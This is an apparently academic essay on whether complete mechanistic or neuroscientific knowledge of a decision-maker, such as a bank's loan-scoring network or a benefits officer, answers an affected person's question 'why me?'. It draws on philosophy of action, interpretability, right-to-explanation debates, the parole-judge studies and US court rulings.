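If stated reasons are unreliable, researchers could try to read a system's beliefs and goals from its internal states instead. David Chalmers (2025) proposes this as a goal for interpretability research in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "Maya has never missed a payment". Believing it, wanting it to be true and thinking it 70% likely are different attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a tool for "thought logging", which would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

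Present methods fall short of this in different ways. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that detects whether a network's activity carries a particular piece of information, but they have to decide in advance what to look for. Methods that search for features without such guidance mostly find concepts rather than propositions. A feature for bankruptcy might be active both when an applicant's file records a bankruptcy and when it records that she has never had one, so finding the feature doesn't reveal what the system takes to be true of her. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it has the problems just described.

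Researchers would also need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. Some philosophers think this depends on what normally causes the state, and others on how the system uses it. Dennett would expect to find the pattern in behaviour and would not insist on a matching structure inside the system. Chalmers's proposal uses both mechanism and behaviour, and doesn't require a system to be conscious.

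This is probably the strongest reason to think that studying a network's mechanism could produce the kind of explanation people give each other. A reliable thought log for a language model assessing loans might record that it believed Maya's area had a high default rate, expected people from such areas to repay less often, and wanted to avoid lending to anyone likely to default. The engineer would have found this by studying the network, and it would read like a loan officer's reason. It would also provide a check on the reasons the model gave her.

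A log for Maya's actual network would contain much less. It might include something like a belief about her area, but nothing in the eleven numbers corresponds to wanting to avoid bad loans, since a charity could use the same numbers to decide whom to help. Zerilli gets the goal from the system's job, which the bank chose. A language model usually receives its task in its input, so if the bank instructs it to refuse risky applicants, an engineer could hope to find that goal inside the network along with the beliefs.

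## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose an engineer did find that a bank's language model had the goal of avoiding risky loans and the belief that people from Maya's area repay less often. Maya would know why the model had recommended refusing her, in much the same sense as she might know why a loan officer had. She could still ask whether the model's reason was good enough to turn her down. Philosophers of action separate these questions by distinguishing several kinds of reason.

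### What explains, what moves and what justifies

An explanatory reason is a fact that helps to explain why someone acted, whether or not they thought of it. A motivating reason is the consideration they acted on. A justifying reason (many philosophers call it a normative reason) is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on it.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives an example of a cause that isn't a motivating reason. Because she is ill, Aruna fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport. The illness explains her absence, but it is a physical cause and not a consideration she acted on.

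*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives an example in which a person's motivating reason doesn't justify what he does. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood for the first time because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. That reason explains why he donates. But he also knows that his doctor could test him just as well without any risk of infecting a patient, so on balance he shouldn't donate.

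All three kinds of reason can differ in a single decision. Suppose a loan officer refuses Leon a loan because his file shows three missed payments. Leon has never missed a payment, but a clerk put another customer's record in his file by mistake. Leon also lost his job that morning and could not have kept up the repayments, but nobody at the bank knows this.

The clerk's mistake explains the refusal, though the officer never thought about it. The officer's motivating reason was that Leon had missed payments, which was false. The lost job is a justifying reason for refusing Leon, but it influenced nobody. Someone who traced every cause of the refusal would find the clerk's mistake and the officer's false belief, but not the lost job.

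### A special sense of "why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a special sense of "why?" applies to it, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who has knocked a cup off a table might explain that they thought they saw a face at the window and it made them jump. This is a cause but not a reason for knocking the cup over, so Anscombe's "why?" doesn't apply. A person can also reject the question by replying that they weren't aware they were doing it.

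Wilfrid Sellars had made a related point about knowledge a year earlier, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He argued that when we say somebody knows something, we place them in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and others can challenge them, rather than only describing what is going on inside them. A thermometer responds reliably to heat, but nobody expects it to defend its reading. Later philosophers extended the idea from knowledge to action. On this view, when Maya asks the bank why her area's default rate counts against her, she wants the bank to give a reason she can dispute.

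By the early 1960s many philosophers had concluded that giving someone's reasons was completely different from giving causes. Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) persuaded many of them otherwise. Suppose a woman opens a window. She wants some fresh air and also wants to hear the band playing outside. Either would be a reason to open the window, but she may have opened it only because of the band. On Davidson's account, this means that only her wish to hear the band caused her to act. Without causes, it is hard to explain how the reason she acted on differs from one she merely had.

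Davidson also explained how reasons could be causes even if no scientific law mentions them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a disaster reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about newspaper pages. An event can be described in many ways, and only some are useful for stating scientific laws. Likewise, the cause of a decision could be described as a wish or as brain activity.

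### The gap argument

With these distinctions, we can argue more carefully that mechanism is the wrong kind of answer. The argument applies only to the criterion reading of "why me?" (why does my area count?) and the authority reading (why does this system get to judge me?).

1. A description of a network's weights and their effects is an account of what happened to an application, and of what would have happened to others.
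2. On the criterion and authority readings, "why me?" asks what entitles the deployer to treat the applicant in this way.
3. No account of the first kind entails an answer to a question of the second kind.

It follows that complete mechanistic knowledge doesn't by itself answer "why me?" on either reading.

The first premise holds even when a description of the network also gives a reason, as in "your area's default rate counted against you", because the description is still a report of what happened. The same is true of a log of a language model's beliefs and goals. If the model acts for reasons, the log is a record of its motivating reasons, and Maya can still ask whether they were good ones. If it doesn't, the log is a record of causes, described in convenient language. The premise is true in both cases, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a network can act for reasons. An engineer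 who calls a unit faulty does go beyond what happened, but only by comparing the unit with what people have decided it should do.

The second premise is not true of everyone who asks these questions. Maya may just be curious about the statistics, and then the bank's old loan files will satisfy her. The premise fits people who want to contest a rule, as in one of Vredenburgh's cases. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal employment regulator that the tests were discriminatory.

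Vredenburgh points out that most people don't have a lawyer for a father, and would not have realised that a "red" was worth contesting. Similarly, a job applicant who learns that her credit score counted against her probably doesn't know that employers use it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use is questionable. To object, she needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant. It would be enough for the employer to show that its rule was permissible, even if it wasn't the best possible one.

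An example can support the third premise without relying on David Hume's disputed view that no "ought" follows from an "is", which philosophers often use to defend such claims. Suppose two banks have identical networks. One included area default rates after checking that they still predicted default and looking for a fairer alternative that worked as well. The other included them because its managers wanted fewer customers from a particular ethnic group. The first bank has a much better answer for Maya, so facts about the network can't settle whether the decision was justified.

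The engineer lacks both facts about the bank and a standard for judging them. A wider investigation could uncover the facts, but the standard has to come from somewhere else, and sometimes the law provides one. Górski cites Article 18(3) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances". Maya could argue that her neighbours' debts are not among her circumstances, and the bank could reply that the local economy is one of them. In that dispute, her best evidence would be that her area took 0.30 off her score.

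### Causes, defeaters and remedies

A follower of Davidson could object that if reasons are causes, a complete causal account must contain them under some description. This is right about motivating reasons. A full history of Maya's refusal would go back through the network's training to the meetings where managers discussed how to reduce losses, and would include their wish to do so. But it might describe that wish only as brain activity, which would explain as little as saying that the event reported on page 5 of one newspaper caused the event reported on page 13 of another.

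However, complete mechanistic knowledge covers only the network, not the managers' wishes. Even the full history would contain only reasons that motivated somebody. Leon's lost job motivated nobody, so it does not appear in any causal account of the decision to refuse him, although it counts in favour of that decision. Davidson's thesis connects causes with motivating reasons, but the gap argument is about justifying reasons. This is why Vredenburgh can remain neutral on whether reasons are causes, and why Babic and colleagues can say that their argument does not depend on the answer.

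Causal facts can defeat a justification even if they can't supply one. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her low income, and an engineer shows that her income made no difference, the bank can no longer justify the refusal on that ground.

Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The algorithm would count her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income, and she could be sent a debt notice. After public campaigns explained the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their own case.

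A defender of the gap argument should accept this. Babic and colleagues come close to resisting it when they compare automated decisions with court rulings. An appeals judge normally reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't ask what motivated the ruling, so they conclude that whether a decision is justifiable matters more than why someone made it. But they concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A bribe is part of what caused the ruling, and it can undermine the ruling even when the stated reasons look sound.

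Even so, showing that a justification fails takes a standard as well as a fact. The Australian notices were wrong because entitlement to benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and knowing how the algorithm divided up their income would not have revealed that rule. Showing that one justification fails also doesn't rule out others, and Leon's bank could offer another if it heard about his job. Even if a bank showed that its network contained no errors and made no hidden use of ethnicity, it would still owe Maya a reason for holding her neighbours' debts against her.

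Still, even under this objection, mechanism matters much more than the phrase "wrong kind of answer" suggests. In many disputes, both sides accept the standard and disagree only about what the system did, and complete mechanistic knowledge would settle many of these.

Many refused applicants want only a cause or a remedy. The gap argument doesn't apply to them, because they are asking about the outcome, and a long discussion of fair lending would be rather insulting to them. But a remedy can raise the other questions again. If the bank told Maya that she would qualify if she moved to another part of the city, she might well ask why she should have to move.

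### Whose reasons?

Anscombe's "why?" is a question for an agent, and the bank is the agent that refused Maya a loan. The bank chose to predict default rather than, say, whether a loan would leave the borrower better off. It also chose the data, the inputs and the cut-off of 0.5. The criterion and authority readings are about these choices.

People affected by automated decisions often see this clearly. Vredenburgh recounts that in 2009 Washington, D.C. set out to improve a school system in which only 8% of eighth-graders were performing at grade level in maths. It began evaluating teachers with a complex proprietary model called IMPACT and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Dismissed teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had been fired, asked the people who had adopted the model how anyone could justify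 evaluating people by a measure they were unable to explain.

A deployer can't pass this question on to a supplier either. Górski compares a bank that buys credit scores from a supplier to a judge who calls an expert witness. An expert's opinion doesn't bind a Polish court. Judges rarely depart from one, but they can't justify a ruling merely by stating that an expert reached the same conclusion.

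The weights are a harder case because training produced the −1.5 on h2, and there may be no motivating reason for it. Before the engineer examined the network, the managers could have turned away Anscombe's question by replying that they weren't aware they were doing this, though they might still be to blame for not checking. If they keep using the network after learning that it can take up to 1.2 points off the score of someone from a high-default area, they are doing so knowingly and need a reason. Complete mechanistic knowledge gives the bank much more to justify without supplying the justification.

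In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that an individual who bases a decision on a system's recommendation can be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the recommendation is available to them. A loan officer who does not know why the system recommended refusing a loan cannot answer for the refusal.

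Companies often keep their reasons to themselves, as Taylor points out, and a better understanding of the network won't reveal them.

### Explanations for self-advocacy

If the reasons Maya wants belong to the bank, how much of them does it owe her? Vredenburgh argues for a moral right to explanation, based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt to their rules. People exercise it when they comment on a proposed rule, plan how to satisfy an existing one, or contest a mistake. Vredenburgh thinks this interest matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and that give some people authority over others.

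Decision-makers would owe people two kinds of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people influence rules and contest decisions. A rule-based causal explanation combines the rule with general facts about what causes the outcome the deployer cares about, such as what makes people more likely to repay a loan. This helps people plan.

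So Maya's bank would have to tell her that it lowers the scores of people from areas with default rates above 0.2, and why it thinks this is appropriate. It would also give her general information about what helps borrowers repay. She needs both, because a network that uses only three figures will not raise her score for building up savings, however much savings help people repay.

Neither explanation includes the causal history of her own refusal or the motives of anyone at the bank. Vredenburgh considers a high-level description of the rules sufficient in most cases, partly because anything more personal would cost deployers too much. For a complicated network, engineers could take the rules from a simpler substitute model. Applicants would also be able to consult experts for free, as welfare claimants have had caseworkers who could tell them which form they forgot to sign.

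Vredenburgh's normative explanation requires less than a full justification. The bank has to give the main reasons for its rule, but not every reasonable person would have to accept them. It could therefore do its duty without persuading Maya. She would still have reasons she could dispute, which is the purpose of the right.

### Judging the outcomes instead

Taylor starts from difference-makers, the factors without which a decision would have gone the other way, and concludes that they are often not enough. Suppose YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles videos the viewer has already watched, and similarity matters because people who watch conspiracy videos are especially likely to go on watching for hours. A viewer who is told only about the similarity gets an explanation that sounds harmless and doesn't learn that the system is exploiting them. Taylor argues that people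 sometimes need to know why a factor counts to evaluate a system for fairness or social harm.

Taylor doubts that anyone can supply such an explanation. Experts may be unable to find the difference-makers in a complex system, and companies would have to accept far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Complete mechanistic knowledge would remove the first difficulty for experts, but Taylor anticipates this kind of assumption and objects that an explanation that exists only in principle is no use to the people who need one.

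Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their results instead. In 2020, for example, British schools replaced cancelled exams with calculated grades, and students at underperforming schools received lower grades. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it works or what anybody intended.

This is a good way to protect groups, but it helps Maya much less. Even if the bank's statistics showed that it refuses too many people from poor areas, she wouldn't know whether it should have refused her. A table of outcomes is also an account of what happened, so the gap argument applies to it as it does to a circuit diagram. Somebody still has to argue that one distribution of loans is fairer than another. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve each of the purposes for which people wanted explanations.

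In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that people who care about outcomes should want explanations. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system helps only if that person knows when to trust it. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate, because when they disagreed with it they usually stuck to their first answer. People can also trust a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a more accurate assistant put in less effort and chose worse than those with a less accurate one.

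These results show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would help, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available mostly fall short. Buijsman proposes requiring that a person be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system, though the system may still support them in other ways. A loan officer could meet this requirement if the system only pointed out missing documents, but Maya's bank could not, because its network makes the decision.

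### Doubts about a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people generally have such a right. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power needs public reasons, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people value about explanations. They also object that supporters of such a right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science.

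Complete mechanistic knowledge would weaken the objection that explaining a decision is impossible, at least where the obstacle is ignorance of the network, but it would not answer the other two objections. If regular audits would catch unfair lending more reliably than letters to applicants, that would remain true even if engineers understood every circuit.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified. Maya's refusal would be such a case if a clerk had mistyped her area's default rate and she was the only person likely to notice. They consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. Whether they are correct depends partly on how often deployers get people's data wrong, which probably differs between a bank and a benefits office.

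Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, challenge Vredenburgh's foundation more directly. An explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go along. A company choosing a head of research, for example, may not know what it is looking for until it meets the right candidate. It would probably choose worse if it had to commit in advance to criteria that outsiders could check. They find a similar trade-off in AI systems and conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to "thick" explanations.

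Complete mechanistic knowledge might make the conflict milder for networks than for people. Engineers could let a network learn its own criteria, then describe them truthfully and have an outside expert check the description, without simplifying the network. But the description might be too long to help an applicant much in advocating for herself.

Cordasco and Véliz accept that people are sometimes also owed thick explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Maya's complaint about her area is about fairness, so she may have a claim to an answer even if they are right about self-advocacy.

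### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues would replace the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. They imagine a patient, Tom, ranked low by an algorithm in the queue for a kidney. They argue that a method like LIME can't give Tom the algorithm's motivating reason, because it describes a substitute model. It can't give him a justifying reason either, because it doesn't track moral considerations. A proper justification would compare how much each patient needs a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed, and would perhaps rule out any use of race.

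Complete mechanistic knowledge would answer the first complaint, since it could give Tom a true account of what determined his position. He would still need the justification. But Babic and colleagues' examples suggest that explanation and justification are hard to separate in practice. In one, 50 white patients in poor health occupy the first 50 places, and 50 younger, healthier Black patients, including Tom, occupy the rest. Babic and colleagues suggest that someone could try to defend even this order if it had been random. A fair shuffle would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so nobody should believe that defence without inspecting the process.

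They also imagine an otherwise fair algorithm that reduces a patient's chances if the patient drives a red sports car, to show that people can understand an algorithm perfectly and still not trust it. That is true, but somebody would have to look inside the algorithm, or test it with an unusually well-chosen set of patients, to find out that it didn't deserve trust.

Górski makes a similar proposal for credit scoring. A bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant laws and contract terms, with an argument that connects them. Rather than technical detail, Górski prefers the information listed in guidelines that the European Data Protection Board has endorsed. Under these guidelines, a deployer should say which categories of data it used, how it built any profile of the person, why the data and the profile are relevant, and how it used the profile in the decision.

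Most of this list concerns choices that only the bank can defend, as the gap argument implies. The last item is different because the bank can't tell Maya how it used her profile without knowing what the network did with it. If the bank guesses, it may end up justifying the use of a factor that made no difference to her score.

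## The complete neuroscience of a human official

If the bank knows what its network did, it can check its letter to Maya against the facts. Nobody can check a human official's letter this way, because nobody can trace a decision through a brain. But suppose a benefits officer refuses a claim, and the claimant receives a correct record of every neural event behind the refusal, with a description of what each group of brain cells was doing. This would be the human equivalent of complete mechanistic knowledge of a network. If the claimant could read all of it and still reasonably ask "why me?", a full account of a network's circuits might leave Maya in the same position.

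### Socrates' bones and a council's brains

The thought experiment has an ancient precursor in Plato's *Phaedo*, which describes Socrates' last hours in an Athenian prison before his execution. Socrates tells his friends that he was once delighted to hear of a book by Anaxagoras, who taught that mind arranges everything. He expected to learn why it was best for things to be as they are, but found only explanations that mentioned air, ether and water.

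Socrates compares this to explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing his body. His bones are hard and jointed, and his muscles tighten and relax, so his legs can bend. He thinks this leaves out the true cause, which is that the Athenians decided to condemn him and he decided it was right to stay and accept the sentence. If he had decided differently, the same bones and muscles would have carried him to Megara or Boeotia. He agrees that he couldn't carry out his decision without them, but he calls it "a very careless and idle mode of speaking" to say that he acts because of them.

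The example is convincing partly because Socrates would have had the same bones if he had run away. They can't explain why he stayed rather than fled, just as Maya's income can't explain why the bank refused her and not Jonas. But something in Socrates' brain would have been different if he had decided to escape, and a good enough neuroscientist could find it in a complete neural record and describe it as his judgement that staying was right. So the argument about bones doesn't show that neuroscience would miss his motivating reason.

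The record would not settle whether he was right to stay. When his friend Crito urged him to escape, they argued about what a citizen owes a city that has condemned him unjustly, and nobody could resolve that argument by examining either man's brain.

Zerilli gives a similar modern example, in which a town council votes to ban buildings above a certain height. To explain its decision, the council could scan each member's brain at crucial moments before the vote, or it could write down the two or three considerations that mattered most to the majority, such as a belief that the ban would protect the area's recreational facilities. Zerilli prefers the short statement, and thinks a full account of the mechanism would hide what residents need to know.

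This is a good argument against posting the scans to every household, but a weaker one against letting anyone look at them at all. Zerilli assumes that the people giving the reason are rational and truthful, but if several members own flats that a tower would overshadow, residents may well want to know whether the recreational facilities had anything to do with the vote. Zerilli also accepts that such an explanation only claims to justify the decision, so residents need to know something about good planning to judge whether it succeeds.

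### One letter, three officers

Suppose Rosa applies to a benefits office for a hardship grant. The rules allow an officer to refuse anyone who has missed two appointments without good reason, but leave the officer some discretion. Rosa has missed two, and she gets a letter refusing the grant on that ground. Any of three officers might have written it.

The careful officer applied the rule. He saw that Rosa had missed two appointments, decided that she had no good reason, and refused.

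The mistaken officer sincerely believes that he did the same. In fact, he disliked Rosa's manner when he interviewed her. He would have excused the missed appointments if he had liked her, and if she had kept them, he would have found another reason to refuse.

The prejudiced officer dislikes people from Rosa's ethnic group. He decided to refuse her when he saw her name, then searched her file for a respectable reason.

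The three letters are identical, and Rosa did miss the appointments. The officers differ in what they would have done if something about the claim had been different:

| Rosa's claim | Careful officer | Mistaken officer | Prejudiced officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| If she had kept both appointments | Grants | Refuses | Refuses |
| If he had liked her manner | Refuses | Grants | Refuses |
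| If she had belonged to another ethnic group | Refuses | Refuses | Grants |

With complete neuroscience, somebody could fill in this table by working out how each officer's brain would have responded to an altered claim, much as an engineer runs altered applications through a network.

The careful officer's neural record confirms the reason he gave in his letter, so Rosa can now be sure that the missed appointments decided her claim. But she may have missed one of them because of a bus strike. The record shows that the officer considered this a poor excuse, but not whether he was right. She may also think that nobody should lose a month's rent over two missed appointments. She could have made both objections on the day the letter arrived, without any neuroscience.

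The mistaken officer's record shows that his letter is wrong, which will surprise him as much as Rosa. She has strong grounds for appeal, because the rules don't allow officers to refuse people for their manner. But another officer could read the same file, apply the rule properly and refuse her again. She has learned that the office handled her claim badly, but not that she was entitled to the grant.

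Neuroscience adds most in the case of the prejudiced officer. The record proves that he would have paid Rosa if she had come from another group. Statistics on hundreds of his decisions might have made his managers suspicious, but they couldn't have proved this. The record also shows that he knew what he was doing, which matters if the office has to choose between retraining him and dismissing him. But it doesn't contain the principle that ethnicity must not count, which Rosa needs to turn a fact about his brain into a complaint of discrimination.

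In each case, neuroscience can show whether the official acted on the stated reason, but not whether that reason was good. Likewise, a description of a network's weights can't show what entitles a bank to use them.

### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know why they decided something. If they are right, mistakes like the officer's may not be rare. In their most famous study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

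Another of their experiments is closer to what happens in a benefits office. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly, and half saw him behave coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them appealing, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. Similarly, an officer who dislikes Rosa might find her excuse about the buses feeble, and sincerely believe that the excuse caused the dislike.

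Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain a choice by thinking of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing their own thoughts. If so, people will be right when the real influence is obvious and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. Officials have a rulebook full of plausible reasons, so their letters may sound sensible whether or not they are accurate.

These experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied an influence because they didn't want to look foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that sceptics have confused a person's decision-making process with its causes, and that people can know the process well while being ignorant of the causes. This may rescue introspection, but it doesn't help Rosa much, because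 she wants to know about the causes too.

More recent evidence gives more reason to trust officials' accounts of their decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options that differ in several respects, as flats differ in rent, size and location. They compared the weight people said they had given each factor with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing completely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

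An officer who weighs a few facts in a file is doing something similar. So officers may be fairly reliable about how they weighed the facts they knew they were considering, but much less reliable about influences such as a claimant's manner. The stockings and teacher experiments suggest that an outside check would be most useful for this second kind of influence.

### The parole judges and their meal breaks

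*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence about real officials. It covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, most of them on requests for parole. The judges' breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end. After the break, the rate returned to about 65%.

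The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues allowed for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme planned. They suspected that making one decision after another tired the judges, who then took the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was. The parole board members they surveyed were unaware that the order of cases made any difference. If the explanation is correct, some judges were in the mistaken officer's position. A judge could have given a prisoner who asked "why me?" a sound legal reason without knowing that the time since the last break had mattered.

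Critics think the order of the cases explains much of the pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who took part in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. These prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that the team did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

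Glöckner also offers an explanation in which the judges are neither tired nor biased. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a sensible judge who wants to stop for lunch on time will avoid starting a case that looks long. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases that would end favourably still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the others. The last cases before a break are therefore mostly refusals, and the judge hears the postponed cases first afterwards. The simulated decline was about as large as the real one. This result depends on judges being able to guess roughly how long a case will take. Without that ability, the drop was only about 15%, and it appeared only because Glöckner followed the original team in leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session.

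*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed newly collected parole decisions from the same setting, made between 2005 and 2008. It found a "similar, though weaker" pattern. Lawyers did not account for the pattern, and there was little sign that time management was the main cause. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study, so the new paper isn't an independent check. The order of cases probably has some effect on judges, but the original fall from 65% to nearly zero very likely exaggerates that effect.

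Complete neuroscience would settle this dispute. If Danziger and colleagues are right, the neural records of some late refusals would show that the judge would have granted the same request an hour earlier. If Glöckner is right, no record would show this, because the pattern comes from the schedule and each ruling was sound. A prisoner could learn from the record whether he was refused parole because the judge was tired. But a tired judge can be right to refuse, so the prisoner would still need to argue that he was fit for release.

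### When courts look into an official's mind

Even without neuroscience, courts have had to decide how far to investigate an official's thinking. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents challenged his order, and their lawyers questioned him about how he had reached it, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and how he had consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should not have had to answer. Litigants can't question a judge in this way, and the Court thought administrators' work deserved the same respect.

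Zerilli and colleagues describe similar restraint in other countries, where appeal courts can often review a judge's use of discretion only within narrow limits and rarely overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe. Even when a judge explains how much weight each factor had in sentencing, nobody can observe how the judge arrived at those weights.

Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) shows when American courts will reject an official's stated reason for a decision. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason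 was contrived and sent the decision back to his department.

The Court held that the evidence in front of Ross could have supported asking the question, and that officials may have unstated motives alongside their stated ones. Ross lost because the only reason he gave was not genuine. His fault was roughly the same as the prejudiced officer's, without the prejudice. He gave a reason that might have been good enough if he had actually acted on it.

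Under these two rulings, a court normally asks whether an official's stated reason is good enough, and asks whether it was genuine only if there is strong evidence of bad faith. The mistaken officer would probably avoid the second question because he is sincere. Complete neuroscience could reveal his mistake, and might persuade people that courts should look more often. But the ruling in Morgan was based on respect for officials as well as the difficulty of reading their minds, so some judges might still refuse to look. Neuroscience also wouldn't make it easier for judges to decide whether missing two appointments is a good enough reason to refuse someone a grant.

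### From the official to the network

The comparison with officials can support an argument about networks:

1. Complete neuroscience would not show that an official's refusal was justified.
2. People still accept a refusal if the official gives a good reason for it, and they investigate the official's mind only to check that reason.
3. A network that refuses people is doing an official's job, so the same standards should apply to it.
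4. People should therefore ask for a good reason when a network refuses them, and look inside the network only to check it.

The first premise carries over to networks easily, because the gap argument applies to neurons and weights alike.

The conclusion is harder to accept, because it depends on there being a reason to check. Rosa's officer worked under a rule that existed before she applied, had a duty to answer for his decision, and gave a reason that she could compare with the facts. Maya's network has none of these. Training produced the −1.5 on h2 without anyone setting a rule about areas. Nobody can summon the network to a hearing, and its output of 0.24 isn't a reason.

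Zerilli and colleagues reply to one version of this objection, that algorithms need stricter standards because nobody can dismiss, fine or disgrace them. They argue that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives to correct. That seems right about punishment. But because the officer has a duty to answer, Rosa can also ask about the bus strike and find out why it didn't excuse her. Maya can't get anything like that from a scoring network, however well it behaves.

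Rosa starts with a reason, and neuroscience would be a way to test it, but in Maya's case somebody has to examine or test the network before anyone can say what the reason might be. The comparison with officials therefore supports looking inside networks more often than we would want to look inside people's heads. Looking inside a network is also easier to justify, because we don't owe a table of weights the respect that the Supreme Court thought officials deserved. A bank may want to protect a trade secret, but courts can handle that commercial interest separately.

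The bank can supply what the network lacks by publishing its rule, appointing someone to answer questions and sending a letter that gives a reason. The bank is then in the official's position, and the network is more like part of the official's brain. If the bank gives Maya a false reason, either it never checked, which was the mistaken officer's error, or it knew and hid the real reason, as the prejudiced officer did.

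A language model can write its own reason, which gives an applicant something to check. But the deployer still has to provide the rule and someone with a duty to answer for it.

### If neuroscience replaced beliefs

This all assumes that officials have reasons. Some philosophers, called eliminativists, doubt that beliefs and desires exist. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that they belong to a folk theory of the mind that neuroscience may one day replace. Zerilli and colleagues compare this possibility to the way people stopped explaining mental illness by evil spirits. On this view, the officer's letter only serves until neuroscience can explain the decision. Complete neuroscience would give Rosa her first accurate answer, and her feeling that it was the wrong kind of answer would be a habit left over from a bad theory. Maya would likewise have to get used to explanations in terms of weights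 and circuits.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that talk of beliefs and desires is at least a useful summary of very complicated brain activity, and they take no side on whether beliefs are real. The usefulness of such talk is a good reason to keep using it for now, but an eliminativist could agree and still expect something better to replace it.

A stronger answer is that Rosa's main question doesn't depend on that theory. The table of the three officers lists only which claims each would grant, not their beliefs or desires. An eliminativist can accept every row, and might one day describe what separates the officers better than anyone can now. The office would still have to decide whether a claimant's ethnicity, her manner or two missed appointments should affect her claim. That is a question about how to treat claimants, not about what goes on inside anyone's head. Even if neuroscientists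 stopped using the word "belief", Rosa could still argue that a bus strike is a good excuse, and the office would still owe her a reply.

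## Relevance, proportionality and the right amount of detail

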